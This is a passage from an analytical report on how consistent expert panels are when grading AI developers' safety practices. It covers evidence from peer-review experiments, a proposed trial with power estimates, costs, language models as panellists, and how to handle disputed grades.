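A company with a D+ could also object that seven other reviewers would have given it a C. Discussion rounds, calibration questions and weights cannot answer that objection, because they apply only to the reviewers already on the panel. Answering it requires a second panel to grade the same evidence. Researchers in other fields have run such tests and found that agreement within a panel was a poor predictor of agreement between panels.

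### What second panels have decided

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. On 24 papers, one committee was unanimously for acceptance and the other unanimously for rejection.

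The 2014 conference had produced much the same result, with the two committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) adjusted for each reviewer's general leniency and estimated that half of the remaining variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. If that were the only source of noise, the average scores of two three-person committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, so members of the same committee may have shared something else that the other committee lacked.

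Neither experiment shows much effect from discussion. In 2021 the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before the reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, and 0.586 afterwards.

Grant panels look less consistent with one another. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, put 42 experienced NIH reviewers into four panels, which drew on a shared pool of 25 cancer research applications. Within each panel, three reviewers scored each application alone, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then met, discussed the better-scoring half of its applications and scored them again. In every panel the three reviewers' scores moved closer together, and the average gap between the highest and lowest shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9. But for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between panels grew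 from 0.71 points to 1.31.

Two panels gave the same application an initial average score of 3.0. In one panel, all three reviewers were about to settle on a 4 when the chair remarked that a 4 was very favorable given the serious concerns they had raised. All three then changed to the worse score of 5. The other panel's final average was 3.0.

The study covered only twelve applications, and the widening just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The design also made widening somewhat more likely, because a panel only discussed applications that its own reviewers had placed in the top half. This kept the first averages close together, so almost any later change would have spread them out. The safer conclusion is that discussion didn't bring the panels together. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment with a similar result. It randomly divided 30 reviewers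 into two panels that assessed the same 65 health proposals, and discussion did not make their scores more reliable.

Replacing the panel also seems to matter more than having it discuss the proposals. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* describes a second review of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, half of which had been successful the first time. The second review changed the decision on 25% of the proposals.

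The closest relative of a Delphi grading panel is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a modified Delphi used in medicine. Doctors rate alone how suitable a procedure is for patients described in scenarios, then meet, then rate again. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) set up three nine-member panels for each of two procedures, choosing members at random from lists of nominated experts. Pairs of panels agreed on whether the procedure was inappropriate in 94% to 96% of scenarios for heart surgery or a similar procedure to restore blood flow, and in 70% to 88% of scenarios for hysterectomy.

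After correcting for chance, agreement was almost identical for the heart procedures (kappa 0.52) and hysterectomy (0.51). The heart panels rated few scenarios inappropriate, so they would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance. They agreed much more closely on which patients needed a heart procedure (0.83). When Shekelle's team applied each panel's ratings to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel could find about twice as much overuse as another in the same hospital records. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings could help compare populations but should not by themselves decide an individual patient's care. Giving one company a letter grade is closer to deciding an individual patient's care than to comparing populations.

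These figures describe final ratings, so they don't show whether the meetings brought the panels closer. A later review that Shekelle co-wrote, Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues' *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012), reached the conclusion stated in its title. The cross-validation evidence for Cooke's classical model doesn't show whether a second panel would give the same answers, because it comes from changing the questions and keeping the same experts.

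### Why discussion can push panels apart

Discussion moves a panel's grade from a plain average towards a weighted one, in which persuasive members count for more. This makes the grade vary more between panels, as performance weights do. If one of seven reviewers has half the influence over the final grade and the other six share the rest, the grade varies as much as a plain average of 3.4 reviewers, assuming that the errors in their initial grades were independent. Grades from different panels would then spread 1.4 times as widely as they would without discussion, even if each panel were unanimous.

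On NIH panels, the assigned reviewers announce their scores aloud, and *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the other members' scores as anchored to those announcements. Under the IDEA protocol, members give their second grade in private, which should weaken this influence but can't remove it, because they have already heard one another argue.

Panels also develop their own idea of what a score means. In the four constructed panels, members challenged a colleague's score 15 times. The panel with the most challenges, seven, ended up the harshest. Its final scores averaged 38.3 on the NIH's 10-to-90 scale, where higher is worse, while the other panels averaged between 31.5 and 32.3, though the panels didn't all discuss the same applications. No panel had been noticeably harsher than the rest before the meetings. Members of a safety panel could similarly come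 to agree that no company deserves better than a C, which would lower the panel's grades without changing how it ranked the companies.

Panels can also disagree for a good reason, which is that one noticed a serious flaw the other missed. NeurIPS found that this explained some of the split decisions when it asked committee leaders about them. Suppose a framework has a buried clause that should lower the company's grade by two letters (two points), and each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting it. In a panel of seven, there is a 52% chance that at least one reviewer does. If the reviewers grade privately, each one who spots the clause lowers the panel's average by only 0.29 points, so the panels give similar grades, nearly all far too generous. If they discuss the framework and whoever spots the clause convinces everyone, about half the panels reach the right grade and the rest are two points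 too high. Discussion therefore reduces the typical error from 1.8 points to 1.4 but raises the spread between panels from 0.2 to 1.0.

Wider disagreement between panels doesn't prove that discussion made the grades worse, so any trial has to measure what the panels noticed as well as how much their grades differed.

### The missing test for AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two separate panels grade the same AI developers from the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute describes no such check for its Index. Colleagues on the same team reviewed SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether an ambiguous passage satisfies a checklist item.

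The closest evidence comes from pairs of scorers within one team. Wan and colleagues report the highest agreement, 89% for transparency indicators. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on promises they had made to the US government, reports 75.6% agreement on 480 items. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement. People who work together and use the same criteria should agree more often than strangers, so two outside panels would probably agree less often on the same items.

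Comparing the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's Index doesn't show whether a second panel would give the same grades, because the evidence, the indicators and part of the panel all changed in between. Anthropic's score went from 2.64 to 2.66 and xAI's from 1.23 to 0.65. xAI's conduct may well explain its fall, but a reader can't separate that from the effect of new graders.

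### A trial that a grading body could run

The institute or a similar body could run the missing test alongside an ordinary edition.

1. Staff prepare one set of evidence sheets and freeze it on a fixed date. They also write a private list of facts that a careful reader should notice, such as an appendix that lets the chief executive overrule the safety committee.
2. They recruit reviewers from a single list sorted by specialism and assign them at random, as Shekelle's team did.
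3. Fourteen reviewers use the plain method, grading as the Index's reviewers do but always with reasons. A few weeks later they grade again without seeing anyone else's answers, which shows how much a second look achieves on its own.
4. Several panels of seven follow IDEA. Each has its own facilitator working from the same script, because a shared facilitator could carry arguments from one panel to the next.
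5. Nobody discusses the companies outside their own panel until every grade is in. NeurIPS could hide the duplication from its reviewers, but in a field this small they would find out, so a written promise is more realistic.

Staff can test the plain method without convening separate panels, because its reviewers never meet. Fourteen reviewers can be split into two groups of seven in 1,716 ways, and staff can calculate the difference between the two groups' average grades for each split. Testing IDEA requires actual panels, because reviewers who have talked to one another are no longer independent.

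The main result would be the variance between panels' average grades for the same company in the same domain. To check the ranking, staff can count how many of the 36 pairs of companies swap places from one panel to another, and report the six pairs among the top four separately. They should also count how many published letter grades change, because those are the grades readers see.

With the variances invented earlier for a panel of seven (0.10 for severity and 0.40 left over), two plain panels would give different letters about two thirds of the time on a scale with pluses and minuses, and about 30% of the time on a scale of whole letters. Both shares would be lower on the Index, where several companies score well inside the F range. A protocol that halved the variance between panels would reduce the two thirds only to 56%. The count of changed letters is worth publishing, but it is too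 insensitive to show whether the protocol worked.

The body also has to say beforehand how it will set the published grade if the panels disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it and the other found no fatal flaw. That rule suits a conference but would inflate companies' grades. Averaging all the panels' grades is simpler, and makes that edition's grades steadier than usual.

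### How many panels and companies

Each company provides $P-1$ independent comparisons between $P$ panels, so with $C$ companies the variance between panels rests on $d = (P-1)C$ comparisons, and the standard error of its logarithm is roughly $\sqrt{2/d}$. The plain arm's variance rests on $13C$ comparisons, because all 14 reviewers count separately. The table gives the approximate chance that a trial detects a difference at the 5% level if the protocol halves the variance, and if it multiplies the variance by 3.4, the increase implied by the widening in the NIH panels.

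| Companies | IDEA panels | Reviewers in total | Detects a halving | Detects a rise like the NIH panels' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 35 | 49% | 93% |
| 9 | 6 | 56 | 80% | over 99% |
| 16 | 2 | 28 | 47% | 92% |
| 16 | 4 | 42 | 86% | over 99% |

A small trial can reveal serious harm but will often miss a real benefit. Adding companies takes fewer people than adding panels. The Index covers nine companies and SaferAI rated twelve, for a total of 16 different companies. Medicine has far more cases. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery*, for example, three panels of physicians scored 2,894 clinical scenarios.

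The figures are somewhat optimistic because they treat companies as independent. A panel that is harsh on one company is probably harsh on others, so there are fewer independent comparisons than the formula counts. Grading six domains helps less than it seems to for the same reason. A convenor who can afford it should add a panel or two, and could include as extra cases a few invented companies whose frameworks contain planted flaws.

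### Regrading and later events

About six months later, the IDEA reviewers would grade the same frozen sheets again, alone and with the companies in a different order. A reviewer who lowered a grade because an appendix persuaded them should still give the lower grade, while one who merely gave way to the others may drift back to their first grade. By then, news about the real companies will have affected everyone's judgement, even if they try to grade as of the original date. The invented companies avoid this problem because there can be no news about them.

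Checking the grades against later conduct is harder. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared its review scores with the papers' citations. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, better scores went with more citations. If safety panels behave similarly, their grades may identify negligent companies but do little to predict which of the better ones will keep their commitments.

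For companies, staff could list dated commitments from the frameworks, and a year later two people who haven't seen the grades could decide whether the company had kept each one. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which would count as breaking the commitment. Each commitment should name an observable act, because ambiguous wording often divided the scorers of the White House promises.

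Only five of the Index's nine companies have a framework with commitments they could keep or break. With five cases, a correlation between grades and kept commitments has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, so one edition can't validate the grades this way. Reviewers could instead forecast whether each commitment will be kept, before and after discussion, and the body could compare the accuracy of the two rounds over many commitments. That would test the factual judgement behind the grades, with enough cases to learn something in a year or two.

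### Results for and against the protocol

Doubling a panel of private graders from seven to fourteen halves the variance that comes from their individual errors, without any rounds or facilitator. IDEA should have to match that. If the variance between IDEA panels is half that between plain panels, and IDEA panels notice at least as many of the facts on the staff list, the protocol is worth using in the Index. If IDEA panels differ as much as plain ones but the members within each panel agree more closely, the protocol has made the grades look more certain without making them more repeatable, and the body should base its stated uncertainty on the spread between panels.

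If the spread rises but the panels notice no more facts, that would be a reason to drop the discussion and keep only the written reasons. If the spread rises and the panels also notice more, they are probably finding different flaws, and the body could pool every panel's findings, circulate them without the grades, and let all the reviewers score once more in private.

A three-panel trial has only an even chance of detecting a halving of the variation between panels, so a finding of no significant difference would be largely inconclusive. The body should publish the trial's size and the results it would count as failure before it recruits anyone. Otherwise it will be tempted to announce the narrower spread of grades within each panel as a success.

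## What the protocols cost, and language models as panellists

Even without a trial, using a structured protocol for an ordinary edition of the Future of Life Institute's Index would take each reviewer much more time than the current method does.

### The arithmetic for nine companies

A reviewer who scores every indicator makes 333 judgements, instead of giving 54 letter grades for domains. If the reviewer answers IDEA's four questions for each judgement, that becomes 1,332 numbers. A second round doubles these figures.

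| What each reviewer gives | Entries in one round | Entries in two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One letter per domain | 54 | 108 |
| One letter per indicator | 333 | 666 |
| Four numbers per indicator | 1,332 | 2,664 |

Spreading percentages over five letter grades is no lighter, because the reviewer has to choose four of the percentages before the fifth follows.

In SaferAI's pilot study on AI-assisted cybercrime, reported in Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, experts had 15 minutes per question: 7.5 to read the material and give a first estimate, 5 to discuss it, and 2.5 to revise. At that pace, one reviewer would need 13.5 hours to give 54 domain grades, or 83 hours, more than two working weeks, to give 333 indicator scores. Seven reviewers would need 583 hours for the indicator scores. At the pilot's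 rate of $200 for a two-hour session, this would cost about $58,000. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put experts' fees at several hundred dollars an hour, and at $300 the total would be about $175,000.

These figures are probably too low. The pilot's experts gave only one number per round, and the team listed the short time for deliberation among the study's weaknesses. The Index's grading sheets fill about 85 pages, not counting the documents they link to.

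Time is also short. The Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it sent out the sheets on 3 June and published in July, so the reviewers, who also have other jobs, had eight weeks at most. Lorenz and Fritz cite an estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. On that schedule, grades based on evidence from early June would appear in September or October, by which time some companies might have replaced the frameworks being graded.

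### Cutting the load

Some of the 333 judgements don't need a panel. Four indicators record whether a company has done a particular thing, such as signing the EU's code of practice or answering the institute's survey. Another four are results on safety benchmarks that outside bodies run. If staff fill in those eight indicators, 261 judgements remain. The panel would still have to decide beforehand how much a signature or a benchmark result is worth.

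The convenor can also send only disputed items to the second round. The drawback is that the panel never revisits a mistake every reviewer made, such as missing the same appendix, because their grades agree. The rule for what counts as disputed matters too. If six reviewers give a B and one, who has read the appendix, gives a D, the standard deviation is 0.76. Three Bs, a C and three Ds have a standard deviation of 1.0. A cutoff of 1.0 would therefore skip the first item, where one reviewer knows something the others don't, and keep the second, where the panel may have different standards. Sending on every item whose highest and lowest grades are at least two letters apart would include both.

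Some items will look disputed by chance. Their grades will tend to move closer together when reviewers score them again, even if nobody has learned anything, so the convenor shouldn't credit all of the narrowing to the discussion. Adding about 20 randomly chosen undisputed items would give a rough idea of how many shared mistakes the rule misses.

Splitting the items among reviewers saves more time. If three people score each item instead of seven, each reviewer handles about 112 of the 261 items. With the variances invented earlier, this raises the standard error of the gap between two companies from 0.34 to 0.52 points, or to 0.58 if different people score the two companies, because one trio may be harsher than the other. Splitting by indicator is therefore better, so that the same three people score all nine companies on risk governance, for example. But then no reviewer has read a company's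 whole record, so the panel can't give an informed overall judgement at the end.

Remote discussion saves travel and makes it easier to find a date, but people are more likely to leave early than at a meeting they have flown to. Two of the nine people who attended SaferAI's online pilot had to leave after the first hour. Discussion by email lets panellists take part at different times, but it took the reef panel about ten days.

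With these cuts, 112 first-round judgements take 14 hours at the pilot's pace, and discussing and revising a quarter of them takes another 3.5. The total of 17.5 hours is not much more than the 13.5 needed to take 54 domain grades through both rounds. Scoring individual indicators would therefore be practical, provided that three scorers per item are enough.

### Two expert panels on AI risk

SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate how much harm AI models could do. This is a different task from grading companies, but it draws on a similarly small pool of people. SaferAI's method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, breaks a harmful scenario into how often someone attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage follows. Experts estimate the parts that lack data.

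The pilot covered one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group has already used phishing emails to get into a large company's systems and now tries to create malware and deploy it there. The organisers told the experts that the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI. They then showed the experts five hacking exercises from a benchmark called Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from seven minutes to five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest one its AI model could solve.

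Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven finished. The team then excluded two of the seven for misreading the question. By the fourth exercise, the published estimates came from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other.

On the fourth exercise, the first group's average rose from 52% before discussion to 58% after it, while the second group's stayed at about 33%. The gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25, while the three members of the first group went from 20 points apart to within five points of one another. The gap had shrunk slightly on the two previous exercises, and five people are too few to prove much, but the pattern resembles what happened on the NIH panels. The first group thought that an AI model able to solve hard exercises would help criminals with limited skills a great deal. The second thought that real malware development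 was so messy that such exercises revealed little about it. Safety reviewers could split in the same way over whether a detailed framework is good evidence of careful conduct.

Murray and colleagues also found that participants had made different assumptions about the victim's defences and how much time the criminals had. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. A grading panel that reviewed the companies from best to worst might have a similar problem, so the convenor should shuffle the order for each reviewer.

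SaferAI's second study was much larger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and convened human experts for one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In each of two rounds, every expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, with a range and a rationale for each of the 50 estimates. Superforecasters ran one online discussion between the rounds. To limit the work, the team skipped any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI.

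Even so, the team says the process takes weeks or months of experts' time. Scoring 333 indicators in the same format would take nearly seven times as much work. The experts showed some signs of strain. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline figure on the sheet, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed the data and found that 13% of the rationale boxes were blank.

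The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on open-ended quantities, such as the number of criminal groups. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the panel's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the disagreement as a reason for doubt. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. This check doesn't measure accuracy, since an expert far from the average may be the only one who is right.

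The team calls its panel a convenience sample and acknowledges that no data exist for checking the answers. It advises against using the exact figures to make decisions.

Recruitment may be the hardest part for a grading body to copy. If safety reviewers accepted at the same rate as those 43 experts, the body would have to invite 33 people to get a panel of seven. The trial described earlier needs 35 to 56 reviewers, which would take about 170 to 270 invitations.

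### Replacing the experts with a language model

For the other eight kinds of attack, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran the model five times, each time giving it a description of a different cybersecurity expert (a persona) whose point of view it was to adopt. When the model was compared with the human experts on the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply along the chain, and the human estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The model also sometimes estimated that a more capable AI would help attackers less, which contradicted its instructions.

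Lorenz and Fritz turned this idea into a complete procedure. Five personas, all running on the same language model, read the evidence and separately write an estimate and a rationale. Another run of the model, acting as facilitator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments on each side without attributing them to anyone. The personas then revise their answers, and the program averages the revised estimates. No human takes part after someone has written the question and collected the evidence.

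Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of the estimates on three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the results of the others, and asked for the missing number. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true results was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents.

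This result is good, but narrower than the headline correlation suggests. The panel answered these questions in a single round, so the test doesn't show that feedback and revision helped. On BountyBench, much of the correlation came from the easy distinction between fixing security flaws and finding them, since agents are far better at fixing them. Within each type of task, the average correlation was only 0.71. Most of the panel's skill came from knowing which AI models are generally stronger. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the agents' names and the description of the benchmark, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks.

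The models' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. The spread between personas was no better a guide to uncertainty, because it narrowed further after feedback.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared model panels with three human panels. In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first human group's by five points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The second human group had only two people left for the later exercises, which makes this comparison less reliable. In the ransomware study, the two models gave very different answers on open-ended quantities. From a baseline of ten criminal groups, the median estimate at the highest level of AI capability was 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1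 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1.

The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' median estimates were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120, and nobody knows yet which is closer to the true figure.

One ransomware question also showed how feedback can make a model panel worse. Experts had to estimate the average ransom, using a sheet that listed a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. On the Claude panel, the fifth persona started from $550,000 but later cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was much higher than the rest. The equivalent persona on the GPT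 panel kept its answer and explained why the others were wrong. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question, and all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

Rerunning the question was easy because the method is cheap. The whole ransomware study cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes each time. At the same rates, 333 judgements would cost about $73 or $500, though longer evidence sheets would raise the price. A convenor could therefore use a model panel to find ambiguous questions before any human reviewer sees them.

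### Using models to grade AI companies

None of this shows that a language model can grade safety practices. In the benchmark test, the panel received other agents' results and had to estimate a missing one of the same kind. The equivalent for safety grades would be to show a model the grades of eight companies and ask for the ninth. That would test whether the model can predict the graders' judgments, but neither success on that test nor agreement with a human panel would show that the grades are right.

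A model whose training data include earlier editions of the Index or SaferAI's ratings may also repeat those grades, and its agreement with the human reviewers would then mean little. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by scoring GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 separately on results published after their training data ended, and found only slightly larger errors. A convenor could do the same with newly published frameworks that no one has graded yet.

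Five personas also provide much less independent judgement than five people. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question before feedback and 0.5 after it. The same persona on the two models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. If the errors of five personas had a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), their average would be only as precise as that of 1.1 independent panellists.

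Mixing models from different companies helps, but those models learn from much of the same text and can share errors. The two sea-level estimates of about 65 millimetres came from models made by rival companies. If the human experts turn out to be right, both models were wrong by about the same amount, and a convenor who saw only the models' answers would have been falsely reassured by their agreement.

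Another problem is that AI companies make the graders. Four of the five models Lorenz and Fritz tested came from companies in the Index (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai). A model might favour its maker because its training included the company's own account of its safety work, or it might be harsher on its maker if the company trained it to avoid self-promotion. Either way, a company that received an F from a competitor's model would have an obvious reason to object.

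Barring each model from grading its own maker doesn't fully solve the problem of favouritism, because each company would then face a different set of graders, some stricter than others. The convenor can instead let every model grade every company and measure the bias. Suppose OpenAI's model grades OpenAI 0.6 points higher than the other models do, and grades the remaining companies 0.2 points higher. The model is then lenient by 0.2 points in general and favours its maker by another 0.4. One comparison could easily be chance, so the convenor should also give each model the same framework under different company names and see whether the grade changes. Policy names would have to change too, since a model will recognise Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy by its title.

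Companies could also tailor their frameworks to a language model grader by running a model on every draft and keeping the wording that scores best. They couldn't ask Stuart Russell and his colleagues to grade 50 drafts. The final version might be a better policy or just a more persuasive one. Keeping the choice of model and the exact instructions secret until the grades come out would make this harder, but it would also make the grading less transparent.

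Models look more useful as assistants whose scores don't count, like the AI agents that the Foundation Model Transparency Index uses to search for disclosures. A grading body could also include a model panel in the trial described earlier and count how many of the facts on the staff's private list the panel found.

Staff could also check the model by adapting Lorenz and Fritz's method of removing evidence and rerunning the panel. They could delete the appendix that lets a chief executive overrule the safety committee and see whether the model's score for that committee rises. If the score stays the same, the model either missed the appendix or gave it no weight, and the human reviewers should not rely on its summary of the framework.

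## Defending a grade when a company disputes it

Some companies will dispute low grades no matter who does the scoring. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, gets a D for its safety framework and replies that the reviewers misread its policy and were hostile from the start. Anyone with the policy can check whether the reviewers misread it, but whether they were hostile is much harder to settle.

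Larkfield's framework promises outside testing before every release but exempts "minor updates". The company says the reviewers thought it could skip the test by calling any release minor. A definition 12 pages later limits the exemption to bug fixes that involve no new training.

### What the convenor could produce

If a company disputes its grade, the convenor of a plain panel like the Future of Life Institute's, which keeps individual grades confidential, can show much less to support the grade than the convenor of a structured protocol can.

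| Record | Plain panel | Structured protocol | Use in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Grading scale and averaging method | Also the questions, rounds, pooling rule and remedy for errors, all dated before scoring | Shows whether the convenor changed the rules after seeing the grades |
| Evidence | The sheets | The sheets and a log of the company's corrections | Shows whether reviewers had the definition |
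| Grades | The average | First and second grades under code names | Shows how much depends on one reviewer |
| Reasons | A few anonymous remarks | A rationale for every grade in both rounds | Shows who misread the policy |
| Tests | None | Forecasts and what happened | Shows whether reviewers expected worse than the company did |

The convenor of the plain panel can confirm that the panel's sheet quoted the definition, but can't tell whether anyone read it. The convenor can ask the reviewers, but by then they know about the complaint, and few would admit to grading a company without reading the whole sheet.

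Under the structured protocol, the first grades were two Cs, two Ds and three Fs, which average 0.86, a D-. All three reviewers who gave an F had mistakenly written that Larkfield could exempt any release. During the discussion, a colleague cited the definition, and two of the three raised their grades to a D. The third kept the F and repeated the mistake in their second rationale. The final average was 1.14, a D.

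Larkfield is therefore right about one reviewer. If that reviewer rereads the definition and changes the F to a D, the average rises to 1.29 and the company still has a D, because a D+ starts at 1.3. If the convenor drops the reviewer instead, the other six average 1.33, which is a D+. Both remedies are reasonable, so the protocol has to specify one beforehand to prevent the convenor from choosing the grade by choosing the remedy.

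A fact-check before scoring might have prevented the argument. Staff would send each company its evidence sheet, without grades, and give it two weeks to point out errors. Larkfield could have used that time to ask staff to print the definition beside the exemption. Each correction would have to cite a document that was public by the cut-off date, and staff would log which corrections they accepted and why. Reviewers would see only the corrected sheet, so that companies could not use this step to lobby them. A company that did not respond would have little reason to complain later about omissions, but it could still object if a reviewer misread a correct sheet.

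To check for hostility, the convenor can start by comparing how strictly each reviewer graded the other companies. After the correction, the third reviewer's D is 0.33 below the average of the other six. If that reviewer's grades for the other companies also run about 0.3 below the panel's, the reviewer is strict in general. If they match the panel's, the gap is specific to Larkfield. That would still be weak evidence of hostility, because single grades in the earlier invented figures vary by about 0.6 for no identifiable reason.

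Forecasts can help a bit more. Suppose the panel's typical guess was that Larkfield would take 60 days to publish its risk report, but it took 20, while the guesses for other companies were about right. That would be some evidence, though weak, that the panel underrates Larkfield, because seven reviewers' errors about the same report count as little more than one error.

These records cannot reveal hostility that the whole panel shares, for instance towards every company that lets others download its models. Only reviewers with a different outlook could expose it, and the convenor has to recruit them before the dispute begins.

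### Cooke's four principles

Cooke and Goossens set out four conditions that a method must meet before anyone calls its results scientific:

- **Open to scrutiny.** Competent reviewers can see all the data, including who gave which answer, and can reproduce the result.
- **Checked against data.** The analyst subjects the experts' numbers to empirical tests.
- **Neutral.** The method for pooling answers encourages experts to say what they believe and doesn't bias the result.
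- **Fair.** The analyst doesn't prejudge the experts before processing their answers.

Larkfield's complaint about the definition is a matter of scrutiny, and the grading body can answer it with the rationales. The second condition can't apply to the part of the grade that is a value judgement. Fairness here means fairness to the experts. Cooke's panels mostly estimate things like how fast a gas pipe corrodes, where there is no graded party to dispute the result, so the list contains no right of reply. A body that grades companies would have to add one.

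The principles also support an argument about the burden of proof. Under Cooke and Goossens's rational consensus, anyone who committed to the method and then rejects its result has to show that the method violated a necessary condition that nobody had mentioned. Rejecting the result because it hurts one's interests doesn't count as rational dissent. This argument works against a reviewer who dislikes the final grade, but not against Larkfield, which never committed to the method. The convenor could publish the draft protocol and invite every company to comment. If Larkfield then raised no objection to the remedy for misreadings, its silence would weaken a later objection, though much less than consent would.

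### What nuclear, food and health regulators learned

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to defend expert judgement against critics since the 1970s. In 1978, a review committee criticised the NRC's 1975 study of reactor accidents. The researchers built a formal process for questioning experts for the next big study, NUREG-1150, which estimated the risk of severe accidents at five plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* credits that process to the 1978 criticism and to a second committee's comments on the draft in 1987.

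That draft got poor reviews from three outside groups, and the NRC's *Briefing on Peer Review and Interim Use of NUREG-1150* (1988) lists what the staff changed as a result. They overhauled how they collected expert opinion, so that readers could trace the reasons for each opinion and see the full range of views. They also reported the mean, median and uncertainty range of each risk, which the draft had not done. One of the three groups, from the American Nuclear Society, looked at the revisions and said it was "cautiously optimistic". Eric Beckjord of the NRC staff told the commissioners that the new elicitation had been very expensive and labour-intensive, and that he hoped to find cheaper methods.

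The revised draft came out in April 1989. In June the NRC set up another committee, of American and foreign specialists, to judge its methods, data and conclusions, according to the NRC's *Special committee review of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's severe accident risks report*. The final version appeared in 1990, three years after the first draft. A safety index published twice a year can't wait that long, but its publishers could submit its protocol to outside reviewers once and then keep using it. The reviewers would probably start with the two faults in the 1987 draft, because a single letter grade published with no reasons and no spread has both.

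*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles that came out of the earlier criticism. The analyst should choose experts who are likely to disagree, train them to avoid common biases in estimating probabilities, and document the findings completely and clearly.

The European Food Safety Authority published its guidance on elicitation in 2014. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the Authority's version of Delphi, in which experts give probability distributions over a fixed number of rounds and the results are pooled mathematically. The method doesn't define consensus. In one application, three melanoma specialists estimated how often a type of advanced cancer spreads, saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revised their estimates once. The analysts then averaged the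 results. A grading body that used this design could not fairly be accused of polling the panel until it agreed.

Soares and colleagues wrote their report as a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They compare five protocols: Delphi, IDEA, Cooke's classical model, the Sheffield elicitation framework and one from the UK's Medical Research Council. In the Sheffield framework, experts estimate alone, then work towards a shared answer with a facilitator. If they can't agree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views. The Medical Research Council protocol pools private answers with equal weights and normally has no discussion.

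The task force doesn't rank the five. It counts a procedure as structured if somebody prepared a protocol in advance and used it, and it concludes that many studies have documented their approach poorly. It cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. In 23 of them, the companies relied on some form of expert opinion for 173 different numbers, and only four appraisals included details such as the questionnaire. The task force suggests that each decision-making body choose one protocol for all its work. A safety index that did this would use the same protocol for every company and every edition.

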